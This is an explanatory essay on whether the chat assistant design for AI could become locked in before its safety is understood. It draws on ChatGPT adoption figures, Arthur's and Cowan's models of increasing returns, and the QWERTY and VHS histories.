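# Could the chat assistant design for AI become locked in before its safety is understood?

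## What the chat assistant design is and what lock-in means

The chat assistant design is artificial intelligence (AI) offered as one general-purpose assistant that converses with people in turns, by text or speech. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude follow the same design. Each company offers one assistant with one recognisable manner, and people use it for help with recipes, tax forms, computer code and disputes with landlords.

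AI can take forms other than the chat assistant, and for most of its history it did. Economists call a design locked in when it persists because switching away from it would cost too much or require coordination that doesn't happen. If the chat assistant design became locked in before researchers knew how safe it is, they might discover a serious flaw too late to do much about it. Whether this could happen depends partly on which parts of the design would become locked in, because they do not all change together.

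### One exchange, four layers

The chat interface consists of a text box, a scrolling conversation and alternating questions and answers. For example, to ask an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, a person types the question into the box and reads the reply underneath.

When a user types a question into the chat box, software places it in a longer document, with markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. There are usually three roles: the system (background instructions from the company or a developer, which the user normally doesn't see), the user and the assistant. The document ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A large language model, which is a program that calculates what text is likely to come next, then adds a word or part of a word. It repeats this with the lengthened document until it produces a marker that closes the turn. Software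 removes the markers and displays the reply. This division of text into marked turns is called the dialogue format, and companies use it both in training and in the programming interfaces they sell to developers.

The closing marker can affect safety measurements. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the label for the human speaker as their stop signal. In tests for offensive language, they found that a model allowed to continue past that label would also write the human's next line, typically a cheerful thank-you. The invented thanks lowered measured toxicity more than the safety techniques being tested did.

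Training, not the format, determines what kind of speaker fills the assistant's turn. It has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast body of text, including books, news articles, code and web forums. Learning to predict text teaches the model a great deal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model cannot continue correctly without having learned how multiplication works. A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and has no fixed character. Given the question about rice on its own, it might add five more kitchen questions, or a forum thread in which strangers disagree.

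Next, in post-training, developers feed the model dialogues in the marked format and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the assistant's replies closer to what the company prefers. Training reinforces helpful and accurate replies and makes harmful ones less likely. The result is the assistant character, a stable set of traits that researchers often call a persona. Marks and colleagues theorize that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining. They distinguish "the Assistant", a character in a dialogue, from the overall system that a company deploys.

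The remaining layer is the general-purpose service. The assistant that answered the question about rice will also check a contract or debug a program, with the same name and manner. A company could instead sell separate tools, and some AI systems do only one job. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and FourCastNet predicts the weather. A customer-service bot has a chat interface and often a character, but it lacks the general-purpose service because it handles only one firm's business.

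### From ELIZA to a billion users

Conversation with computers is much older than language models. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that played the part of a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Users knew that it was a simple program but still felt understood, which troubled Weizenbaum. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) quotes his remark on "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding". ELIZA had a chat interface and a character of sorts, but it had no learned model and could only keep the conversation going.

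The clearest early statement of the modern design came in December 2021, when Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a general-purpose, text-based assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. They wanted to use it to study alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human preferences and values. Most earlier work had tested one technique on one narrow problem. They argued for a general system because one that accepts any request can fail in many ways, which researchers can then look for. They stated that they had not achieved their goal.

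Their first assistant needed no post-training. They placed a prompt of about 4,600 words in front of each question, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaved well. Two of the team wrote the prompt ad hoc, before there were any tests to tailor it to. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often steered away from harmful behaviour. The team attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt supplied.

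They then trained that effect into the model, a step they called context distillation. Given the prompt C, a model assigns probabilities P(X|C) to the text X that follows. The team trained a model to match those probabilities as closely as possible without the prompt, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The assistant character had been defined in a text that the team could rewrite at will, but it was now part of the model's parameters, where changing it means more training.

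Anthropic published its next paper on the subject, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in April 2022. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training then favours the kind they prefer. The researchers thought the results were promising but the work was still at an early stage. They also worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that would show up in subtler situations.

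OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months later. Nick Fox, a Google executive, says in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026) that its success surprised him because consumers embraced it even though it was slow and inaccurate. The public adopted it in large numbers before it worked well and before there was evidence on its safety. Ghosh and colleagues, who are critics of the design, call the turn to chatbots one of the sharpest pivots toward a single way of interacting in recent computing history. That seems right as a description of what the public uses. They also see a decline of specialised systems, which is less obvious, since scientists still rely on tools like AlphaFold.

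ChatGPT took five days to reach one million sign-ups and about a year to reach 100 million weekly users, according to 문 (2026) in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*; OpenAI announced a billion users on 31 July 2026. At a briefing on 2 December, the company gave its latest figures of about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one user in twelve (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The number of people is probably lower, because someone with several accounts, devices or browser cookies can be counted more than once, as OpenAI acknowledged in a study cited by Radar Digital in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

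Most of these people come to chat. OpenAI also sells agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. ChatGPT Work handles jobs across apps and files, and Codex writes software. In September 2026 the two together had just over 35 million weekly users, about 3 percent of ChatGPT's total, according to company figures that the Chinese portal 新浪网 published in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). About 2.5 million businesses were using OpenAI's products. User counts understate how much agents are used, because one agent can work for hours on a single instruction, but for now the typical AI user is still chatting.

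### Locked into what?

Electrical plugs are a simple case of lock-in. Different countries settled on different shapes, as much because of who did what first as because of which shape was best. This is path dependence, meaning that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Once a country has its plug, electricians fit matching sockets and manufacturers make matching appliances. These are complementary investments, meaning spending on tools, skills, rules or data that are worth more if a given design stays in use. A household that wanted a different plug would have to replace its sockets and adapt or discard its appliances, and the total it would spend or lose is its switching cost. It would also find no compatible products in the shops. So a somewhat better plug won't be widely adopted unless nearly everyone switches together,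 and nobody arranges that. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known model of how an early lead becomes lasting when each adoption makes the next more attractive.

People may keep a design because it suits them better than the alternatives, so its persistence alone is weak evidence of lock-in. The chat assistant's 1.2 billion weekly users are mainly evidence that people like it. Showing lock-in would require evidence that users and firms stay with the design even though a better one is available, and that they stay because of the cost of switching or a lack of coordination.

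Lock-in can tie a firm to one company's version of a product or to a kind of system. A firm faces vendor lock-in if it has built up two years of instructions and stored conversations with one AI supplier, in a form that no rival can import. A firm faces design lock-in if its software sends every request as a series of system, user and assistant turns. It may be able to change suppliers in a week, because they all accept something similar, but it would have to rebuild that software for a system that does not work in turns.

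A design can be locked in even when customers are free to change vendors. In November 2025 Fortune reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was moving to Google's Gemini 3 after using ChatGPT every day for three years. He changed vendors but was still using a chat assistant. Many others seem to have been free to switch too. According to US media reports relayed in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI missed its target date for a billion users as rising competition from Google and Anthropic, which also sell chat assistants, slowed its growth. Such competition weakens each vendor's hold on its customers but leaves the design in place. It may even entrench the design, since each rival that adopts it makes it more of a standard.

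The layers can also be separated. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", which Fried (2026) describes in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* as personal agents that work toward a goal in the background, within limits the user sets, and get in touch when they need attention. Fried thinks ChatGPT defined the chatbot era but will have to earn that status again as people move from talking with AI to giving it tasks to do. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* that a user can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and that it keeps working after the user closes the chat. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published in December, a dot notices a price cut on a television its owner bought weeks earlier and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

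The interface here is changing. The assistant now has a pet name and colourful fur, and the strict alternation of question and answer is disappearing. But the service is still a single assistant that takes on almost anything.

The dialogue format has also persisted while the assistants built on it changed. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that had come to involve more than one person, in families, groups of friends and workplaces. Assistants in these settings can remember, use tools and act for people, yet standard templates still put all human input under a single "user" role, so an assistant can mistake a bystander's words for an instruction from its owner. This doesn't show that the template would be hard to change. The character can also change while the interface and the markers stay the same,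 as it would have if Askell and colleagues had replaced their 14 polite conversations with 14 curt ones. Because these parts can change separately, a forecast that chat windows will disappear is weak evidence about lock-in.

### Two processes in a race

The chat assistant design becomes harder to change as people form habits around it and firms build software, skills and rules to fit it. Meanwhile, researchers and users are learning how safe it is. Let *t*₁ be the moment after which the people able to replace the design would no longer do so, even if they learned of a serious flaw, because switching would take too much money and effort. Let *t*₂ be the moment when the evidence is good enough to reveal such a flaw. Lock-in is a safety problem only if the design has a serious flaw and *t*₁ comes before *t*₂, though lock-in to a safe design could still hinder inventors.

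The date of lock-in and the date when safety is understood can both shift. People will give up more to escape a catastrophe than an annoyance, so a grave and obvious danger could break a lock-in that a moderate or disputed one would not. Each layer also has its own *t*₁, and a web page is easier to redo than a character trained into a model. A change in the design can also push back the date when safety is understood. Keverenge reports that a dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Years of evidence about an assistant that only answered questions will be less useful for understanding one that acts before anyone asks. Some of the safety work then has to start again, while investments in the unchanged layers keep accumulating.

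This kind of lock-in concerns a technical design. It is separate from the larger fear that AI could make one set of values or one political regime permanent.

In 2021, Askell and colleagues envisioned that researchers would first try to align a general assistant as capable as the models of the time, and others would then probe the result. If these attempts kept failing, that would be a reason for more cautious norms about scaling up and deploying such systems. Within a year, the public had access to ChatGPT, an assistant of the same general kind, while researchers were still working on the first step.

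## How increasing returns can turn an early lead into a lasting one

Whether lock-in comes before understanding depends partly on how quickly an early lead becomes permanent. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall considered competing firms that all become more efficient as they grow. He thought one would take the whole market, but could not work out which, beyond supposing that it would be the firm that got a good start. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, treated the growth of a market as a random process, which allowed him to calculate the odds. The Economic Journal published a version of the paper as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

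### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B on the spot and keep it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A. The other half, the S-types, prefer B. They arrive in random order. Both technologies have increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each adoption makes the next one more attractive. If *n*A people have already chosen A and *n*B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

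| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type (prefers A) | *a*R + *r* × *n*A | *b*R + *r* × *n*B |
| S-type (prefers B) | *a*S + *s* × *n*A | *b*S + *s* × *n*B |

The first term in each cell is the value the technology would have if nobody else had adopted it, so *a*R is larger than *b*R, and *b*S is larger than *a*S. The numbers *r* and *s* are the value that each earlier adoption adds.

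An S-type, who prefers B, chooses A when *a*S + *s* × *n*A exceeds *b*S + *s* × *n*B, that is, when A's lead, *n*A − *n*B, is greater than (*b*S − *a*S)/*s*. Likewise, R-types choose B once B's lead is greater than (*a*R − *b*R)/*r*. Each threshold is the strength of a person's preference divided by the value to them of one more fellow adopter.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. Each adopter's preferred technology is worth 10 points at the start and the other is worth 8, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. A lead of 20 adoptions therefore offsets the 2-point preference. Until one technology is 20 ahead, R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each new adopter, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. Once either technology leads by 20, everyone chooses it, assuming that ties go to the leader,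 and its lead only grows.

A fair coin does not change the average lead, so if A starts 10 ahead, its average final lead must also be 10. The contest can end only with A 20 ahead or 20 behind. If *p* is the probability that A wins, then 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 10, which makes *p* 75 percent. If the two technologies start level, the same calculation gives each a 50 percent chance of winning.

The average length of the contest can be calculated from the square of the lead. Each adoption changes a lead of *d* to either *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of their squares is *d*² + 1, so the square of the lead rises by one per adoption on average. The contest ends when the lead reaches 20 and its square reaches 400, so it lasts 400 adoptions on average. About half of all contests end within 300 adoptions, and about 6 percent last more than 1,000. Stronger increasing returns shorten the contest.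 If each adoption added 0.2 points instead of 0.1, the threshold would be a lead of 10 and the average length would be 100 adoptions.

Luck matters much less when one group is larger. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* extends the calculation to unequal groups. If 55 percent of arrivals prefer A, A wins about 98 percent of contests from a level start, and about 87 percent when B starts 10 ahead. A modest majority can therefore overcome a substantial head start. If most people preferred chatting to the other ways of using AI available in 2022, the chat assistant's success may owe little to accident, though increasing returns could still make the design hard to displace.

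### Unpredictable, inflexible and possibly worse

The first of Arthur's four conclusions about markets with increasing returns is that they are unpredictable. An observer who knows everyone's preferences and payoffs can tell that one technology will take over, but can't tell which one without knowing the order in which people choose.

Small events, such as who happens to choose first, determine the result. In a group where 30 people prefer A and 30 prefer B, all 60 end up with A if 20 of those who prefer A choose first, but the same 60 people, with the same tastes, all end up with B if 20 of those who prefer B choose first.

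The market also becomes inflexible. Suppose a government pays one point to anyone who chooses B. If it starts at the outset, B's supporters keep choosing B until A leads by 30, and A's supporters switch once B leads by 10. This raises B's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. If the government waits until A leads by 100, even B's natural supporters will need more than 8 points to choose it, and the subsidy needed rises by 0.1 points with every further adoption. Arthur concluded that timing is all-important under increasing returns. He also warned that a subsidy large enough to revive the trailing option could drive out the leading one.

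News of a safety flaw would work much like that subsidy. When A is 100 ahead, a discovery that lowered its value by 5 points would change no one's choice, but one that lowered it by 15 points would change everyone's. This assumes that the people choosing bear the harm themselves. If the harm fell on others, even a serious flaw might not change their choices.

Finally, the worse technology may win. B might start out worse than A but improve faster with use. Each person in turn could then sensibly choose A, and B would never get the adoptions it needed to overtake A. Arthur's critics consider this unlikely where someone stands to profit from B.

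Without increasing returns, small events average out and market shares become predictable. With constant returns (*r* and *s* both zero), people always choose what they naturally prefer, and a subsidy too small to outweigh that preference has no effect. The lead has no limit, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions it is typically about 100 either way, which puts A's share within about half a percentage point of 50 percent. With diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive. If each one took away 0.1 points, people who naturally prefer A would choose B once A was more than 20 adoptions ahead, which would shrink the lead. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power in Norway, which becomes more expensive once the best sites are gone and so shares the market with oil.

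| Returns to adoption | Is the result always efficient? | Can a small subsidy always affect later choices? | Are market shares predictable? | Do small events average out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Even with increasing returns, two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off before either is far enough ahead to push out the other. Differences in what people need can also keep both in use. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted into the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

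Arthur's model demonstrates that lock-in can happen, but he wrote that it remained to be shown whether the model described any part of the real economy. Some of its assumptions fit AI badly. Arthur's adopters choose once, cannot wait and keep what they chose. Someone who uses a chat assistant today can try another kind of system tomorrow or use both, though a firm that builds its software around the dialogue format is closer to Arthur's adopter. Arthur also assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology, but companies promote their AI products heavily.

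### Options that nobody tries

Arthur's adopters know exactly what they will get from each technology, but nobody choosing an AI system knows that, least of all about its safety. The economist Robin Cowan studied what happens when people can learn a technology's merit only by using it. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes the underlying problem as that of a gambler at a slot machine with several arms, each with its own probability of paying out. The gambler wants to win as much as possible over time, but each pull gives information about only one arm.

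For example, suppose the gambler knows that arm A pays out 45 percent of the time. Arm B pays out 60 percent of the time, but the gambler doesn't know this and considers every rate equally likely. The gambler also values a win on the next pull at 90 percent of a win on this one. The best plan is to start with B, because it might be excellent. But there is a 16 percent chance that the first two pulls of B both lose. The gambler's estimate of B then falls to 25 percent, and the best plan is to go back to A. The gambler never pulls B again, so never corrects the estimate, and stays with the worse arm despite having followed the best plan throughout.

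Cowan (1987), in *Backing the Wrong Horse*, combined this problem with increasing returns and put a central planner in charge of every choice. The planner does better on average than a free market, which fits Arthur's observation that individuals pick the best option available to them and have little reason to experiment when the benefits would mostly go to later adopters. But one technology still takes the whole market in the end, and the planner cannot guarantee that it is the better one. With increasing returns, the planner eventually rules out an option for good, which never happens without them. Cowan's simulations suggested that stronger learning effects make this happen sooner and make the inferior technology more likely to win.

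This mechanism could matter more for AI safety than Arthur's. People can learn a great deal about what goes wrong with chat assistants by using them, but much less about whether a system with no single character, or one that does not converse at all, would be safer. Researchers might therefore thoroughly document a flaw in the current design and still be unable to show that any replacement would be better, which a company would also want to know before deciding whether to switch.

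The comparison with a slot machine is too pessimistic in one way, because a gambler can learn only by playing for real money, while engineers can run experiments. Research by Cowan and Foray suggests that simulation and similar tools lower the cost of learning, so developers can afford to keep exploring alternative designs for longer. Some experiments on AI assistants take little time or money, such as rewriting the prompt that defined Anthropic's first assistant character. It would take far longer to find out how a different kind of system affects people who use it every day for years.

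Using the leading option can also reveal its flaws. A gambler whose usual slot machine keeps losing will eventually try another. Gamblers stay longest with a machine that pays reasonably well, and a design whose harms were rare or slow to appear could seem to work reasonably well for a long time.

### Where the returns could come from

In Arthur's model, *r* and *s* can stand for any benefit that grows with adoption. Only some of these benefits would tie people to the chat assistant design rather than to one vendor or to AI in general.

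One source of increasing returns is learning by use. In Arthur's example, supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once they had spent time in the air. AI companies can likewise use conversations to learn which replies people prefer and where an assistant fails, and some of that knowledge applies only to assistants that answer in turns. However, a company can keep much of what it learns private, which would strengthen vendor lock-in more than design lock-in. Users also learn to phrase requests well, a skill they can take to any rival chat assistant but that may be less useful with a system that acts without being asked.

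Such gains do not continue indefinitely. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) presents a model in which experience can improve each technology only so far, so long-run growth requires repeated switches to better ones. Each switch in the model loses some of the expertise people have built up. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) similarly describes increasing returns as strongest early in a technology's life and giving way to diminishing returns as the market fills up.

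Unruh, explaining why economies stay with fossil fuels, also lists economies of scale, where a producer spreads fixed costs over more customers. Training a large model is such a fixed cost. But pretraining produces a base model, which developers could also use for something other than a chat assistant, so economies of scale favour large general models more clearly than they favour chat assistants.

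Network effects arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as with telephones. The direct effect looks weak for chat assistants, since having neighbours who use the same assistant does not improve the answers a person gets. An indirect effect is more plausible, in which a large number of users attracts developers, who connect their apps to the assistant and make it more useful. Connections that work with only one company's assistant add to vendor lock-in, while those that work with any chat assistant favour the chat assistant design. Connections that an entirely different kind of AI system could also use would not have either effect.

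A design can also persist because its parts have to fit one another, which economists call technical interrelatedness. Puffert's example is the railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson took it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railways use it today. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in service, but the gauge has lasted because track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever remains.

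The dialogue format similarly connects AI models and the software that developers write for them. If a company trained its next model on a different format, its customers would still have programs that used the old one. A developer who wanted to abandon conversational turns would still need a model that could work without them. This is in theory the strongest candidate for design lock-in, but its strength in practice depends on how well software can translate between formats, since writing a translator costs far less than relaying a railway.

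Expectations can add to all of these effects. Unruh notes that as more people adopt a technology, users and producers become more confident about its quality, performance and permanence. Arthur found that lock-in can get worse when people rationally anticipate what later adopters will choose. A firm that expects everyone else to keep building for chat assistants has a reason to do the same, and if enough firms think this way, they will be right. Growing confidence is a particular problem for safety because people may take a product's popularity as a sign that it is safe, even when nobody has tested it. Expectations can also weaken lock-in. If developers come to believe that people will soon hand tasks to agents instead of chatting, they may abandon the chat window early, even if they keep the dialogue format and the assistant character.

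Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for early choices to shape later ones. A limit on money, space or time can also make later choices depend on earlier ones, because choosing one option uses up what another would have needed. AI companies have limited computing power and a limited number of skilled researchers. A company that commits most of both to improving its chat assistant has less left for testing a different design, even if users gain nothing from other people adopting the assistant.

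## What the critics of lock-in found in the keyboard and videotape cases

Arthur showed that a market could settle on the worse of two technologies, but he left open whether real markets do. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined two of the best-known supposed examples, the typewriter keyboard and the videocassette, and concluded that the market had not chosen badly in either case. They also argued that Arthur's model leaves out people who can see a mistake coming and make money by preventing it.

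### Three degrees of path dependence

Almost everything in an economy depends in some way on what people did earlier. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) therefore distinguished three degrees of path dependence, by whether the result was bad and whether anyone could have prevented it.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, people could feasibly have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not.

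Liebowitz and Margolis illustrated this with imaginary versions of the contest between two videocassette formats, VHS and Betamax. If the two were equally good, VHS's victory would be first-degree. If Betamax later improved in a way early buyers could not have predicted, it would be second-degree. It would be third-degree if most buyers had preferred Betamax all along but each wrongly believed the others wanted VHS.

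Only the third degree is a remediable error, and the test for it is strict because it includes the cost of organising a switch. If persuading millions of people to change together would cost more than they would gain, Liebowitz and Margolis regard staying put as efficient. A high switching cost therefore does not prove an error. If the chat assistant became locked in and researchers later found a flaw that nobody could have detected in time, that would be second-degree path dependence, however much damage the flaw did.

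### Foresight and ownership

Arthur used a simpler example to show how the worse technology could win. Everyone has the same tastes, and the payoffs are:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

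The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so chooses A, and every later adopter does the same. The hundredth adopter gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if everyone had chosen B.

Liebowitz and Margolis asked what these people know. With a video format, early buyers also benefit when others join later, so each buyer cares about the final number of users. If everyone knows the table and expects 100 adopters, they can all see that B will be better and choose it. But this works only if they also expect one another to choose B, because someone who expects the other 99 to choose A would still expect to get 19 from A and 4 from B.

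Liebowitz and Margolis compared a technology to a town where firms benefit from having neighbours. No firm wants to arrive first, but a landowner can offer the first few firms cheap leases and recover the money from the higher rents that later firms will pay. A patent holder can likewise subsidise a technology's first users and recover the money from later ones.

Based on the table, the owner of B must pay the first ten adopters 6 points each and the next ten 3 points each to win them away from A, a total of 90 points. The third ten need no subsidy if ties go to B. After that B is worth more than A, and the owner can charge the difference, 3 points each for adopters 31 to 40 and 6 points each for adopters 41 to 50. The owner has recovered all 90 points by the fiftieth adopter.

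If A also has an owner who offers subsidies, B's owner can still outbid A's, because with 100 adopters B creates 1,750 points of value in total and A creates 1,450. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, but that is the total for 110 adopters.) Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that a remediable error requires someone who knows that B is better and passes up the profit, while most adopters know only their own next payoff. They considered this combination unlikely.

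The argument is strongest when one owner can collect most of the gains, and weaker when the better option is a general idea that competitors can copy. A company that spent heavily to establish a new kind of AI system might soon face rivals selling the same thing, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Owners can also profit from blocking a switch to something better. Farrell and Klemperer argue that dominant firms often earn more when their products are incompatible with competitors' products, even if this is inefficient. Puffert points out that in most of the cases economists discuss, nobody could foresee the payoffs, so a potential owner of the better option would not have known that it was worth subsidising.

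### The typewriter keyboard

The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in in a 1985 article. Christopher Latham Sholes and his associates developed the layout in the early 1870s, partly to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. In David's account, QWERTY won because typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout.

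In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, introduced a keyboard that he said was faster and easier to learn, but few people adopted it. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, quotes David's statement that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. If so, the failure to switch was a large and remediable error. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that employers would have been turning down a return of 2,200 percent a year.

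They found that hard to believe and went looking for the Navy study. Several large libraries could not find it, but an organisation called Dvorak International eventually supplied a copy from the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their research published in the magazine Reason, describes the study. In 1944, the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists, who received extra training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained only 28 percent.

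However, the Navy experimenters measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists they used the average of the first four tests and the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the adjustment to the starting speed alone had cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The experimenters also recorded that the Dvorak group had unusually good dexterity for such slow typists, so they might have improved quickly on any keyboard. They gave no dexterity figures for the QWERTY group. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboards, the experiment was run by Dvorak, who owned the patent.

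Strong's own study, for the US General Services Administration in 1956, had a better design. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. When they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. He had only 20 typists, and Lewin notes that even Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider the study faultless. But two later tests also found that retraining was slow. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours, and typists at Oregon State University reached at most 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours.

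Whether an experienced typist should switch is a different question from which layout is better for a beginner. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage over QWERTY of 2 to 6 percent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent.

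At a gain of 5 percent, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would need about 2,100 hours of typing to make up the time. That is a little over a year for a full-time typist and nearly six years for someone who types for an hour a day. A beginner would not have to retrain but would still find QWERTY on almost every desk. Computers have made it very easy to change the layout, but few people have done so. QWERTY therefore looks slightly worse than the best alternative, but not by enough for most people who already know it to benefit from switching, which makes it a case of mild lock-in without a remediable error.

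QWERTY was also well suited to the first typewriters. Their metal arms, or typebars, hung in a ring and tended to jam when a typist struck two neighbouring ones in quick succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that typing out Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, would have meant striking neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times on an early QWERTY machine and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was not meant to make people type slowly, a popular story that Yasuoka and Yasuoka reject. But modern keyboards have no typebars, so the layout has outlived one of the main reasons for it.

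The critics were less successful in explaining how QWERTY won. Popular histories credit a contest in Cincinnati in 1888, in which a touch-typist on a QWERTY machine beat a rival who used another layout and hunted for the keys. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests, including one of a typist who had reached 126 words a minute on a non-QWERTY keyboard. But as Puffert points out, David based his explanation on typing lessons rather than one contest. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that manufacturers could have taught people to use their own keyboards, but they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

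### Why VHS beat Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. Betamax then lost to VHS, which JVC had developed. In 1990 Arthur used the contest to illustrate increasing returns. He suggested that if Betamax was technically superior, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice.

Liebowitz and Margolis found that the two machines used very similar technology and differed mainly in the size of their cassettes. Sony wanted a cassette as small as a paperback, which at first held only an hour of recording. JVC made its cassette larger so that it could hold two hours, enough for a film. Sony then reached two hours by running the tape more slowly, which reduces picture quality. When the American company RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game, JVC's parent company, Matsushita,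 also slowed the tape and had a four-hour version ready in six weeks.

RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months. By mid-1979 VHS was ahead by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax does not seem to have had a better picture. Of four reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports*, two preferred the VHS picture, one preferred Betamax and one found no difference.

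Playing time best explains why VHS took the lead, but increasing returns help explain why Betamax then disappeared. Puffert describes research by Cusumano and colleagues, who also credit JVC with recruiting strong partners and its allies with building factories quickly. Other manufacturers and distributors then chose VHS because they saw others choosing it. Video rental shops became important only once VHS was well ahead, and they strengthened its lead by stocking more films on VHS.

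An early lead was therefore not enough to protect a product when a rival had a clear advantage that customers cared about. Buyers could easily check how long a tape would record, but they would find it much harder to compare the safety of two AI systems, so a safer design might not win customers in the same way.

### David's answer and the railways

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the critics had defined the problem so narrowly that it would almost never occur. If everyone knows that switching would leave them better off after all costs, including the cost of organising the switch, rational people will already have switched, so such situations would be "as scarce as hens' teeth". David used "lock-in" for any stable state, good or bad, that people will not leave without an outside shock. That includes a situation where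 everyone would be happier if they all moved but nobody can arrange it.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, also objected to counting only the costs that remain today. Many older computer programs could not handle dates after 1999, and he put the likely cost of fixing them at $300 billion. By then it made sense to pay, and replacing all the software would have cost even more. An economist who looked only at the choices available in 1999 might find no error, but different choices decades earlier could have avoided much of the bill.

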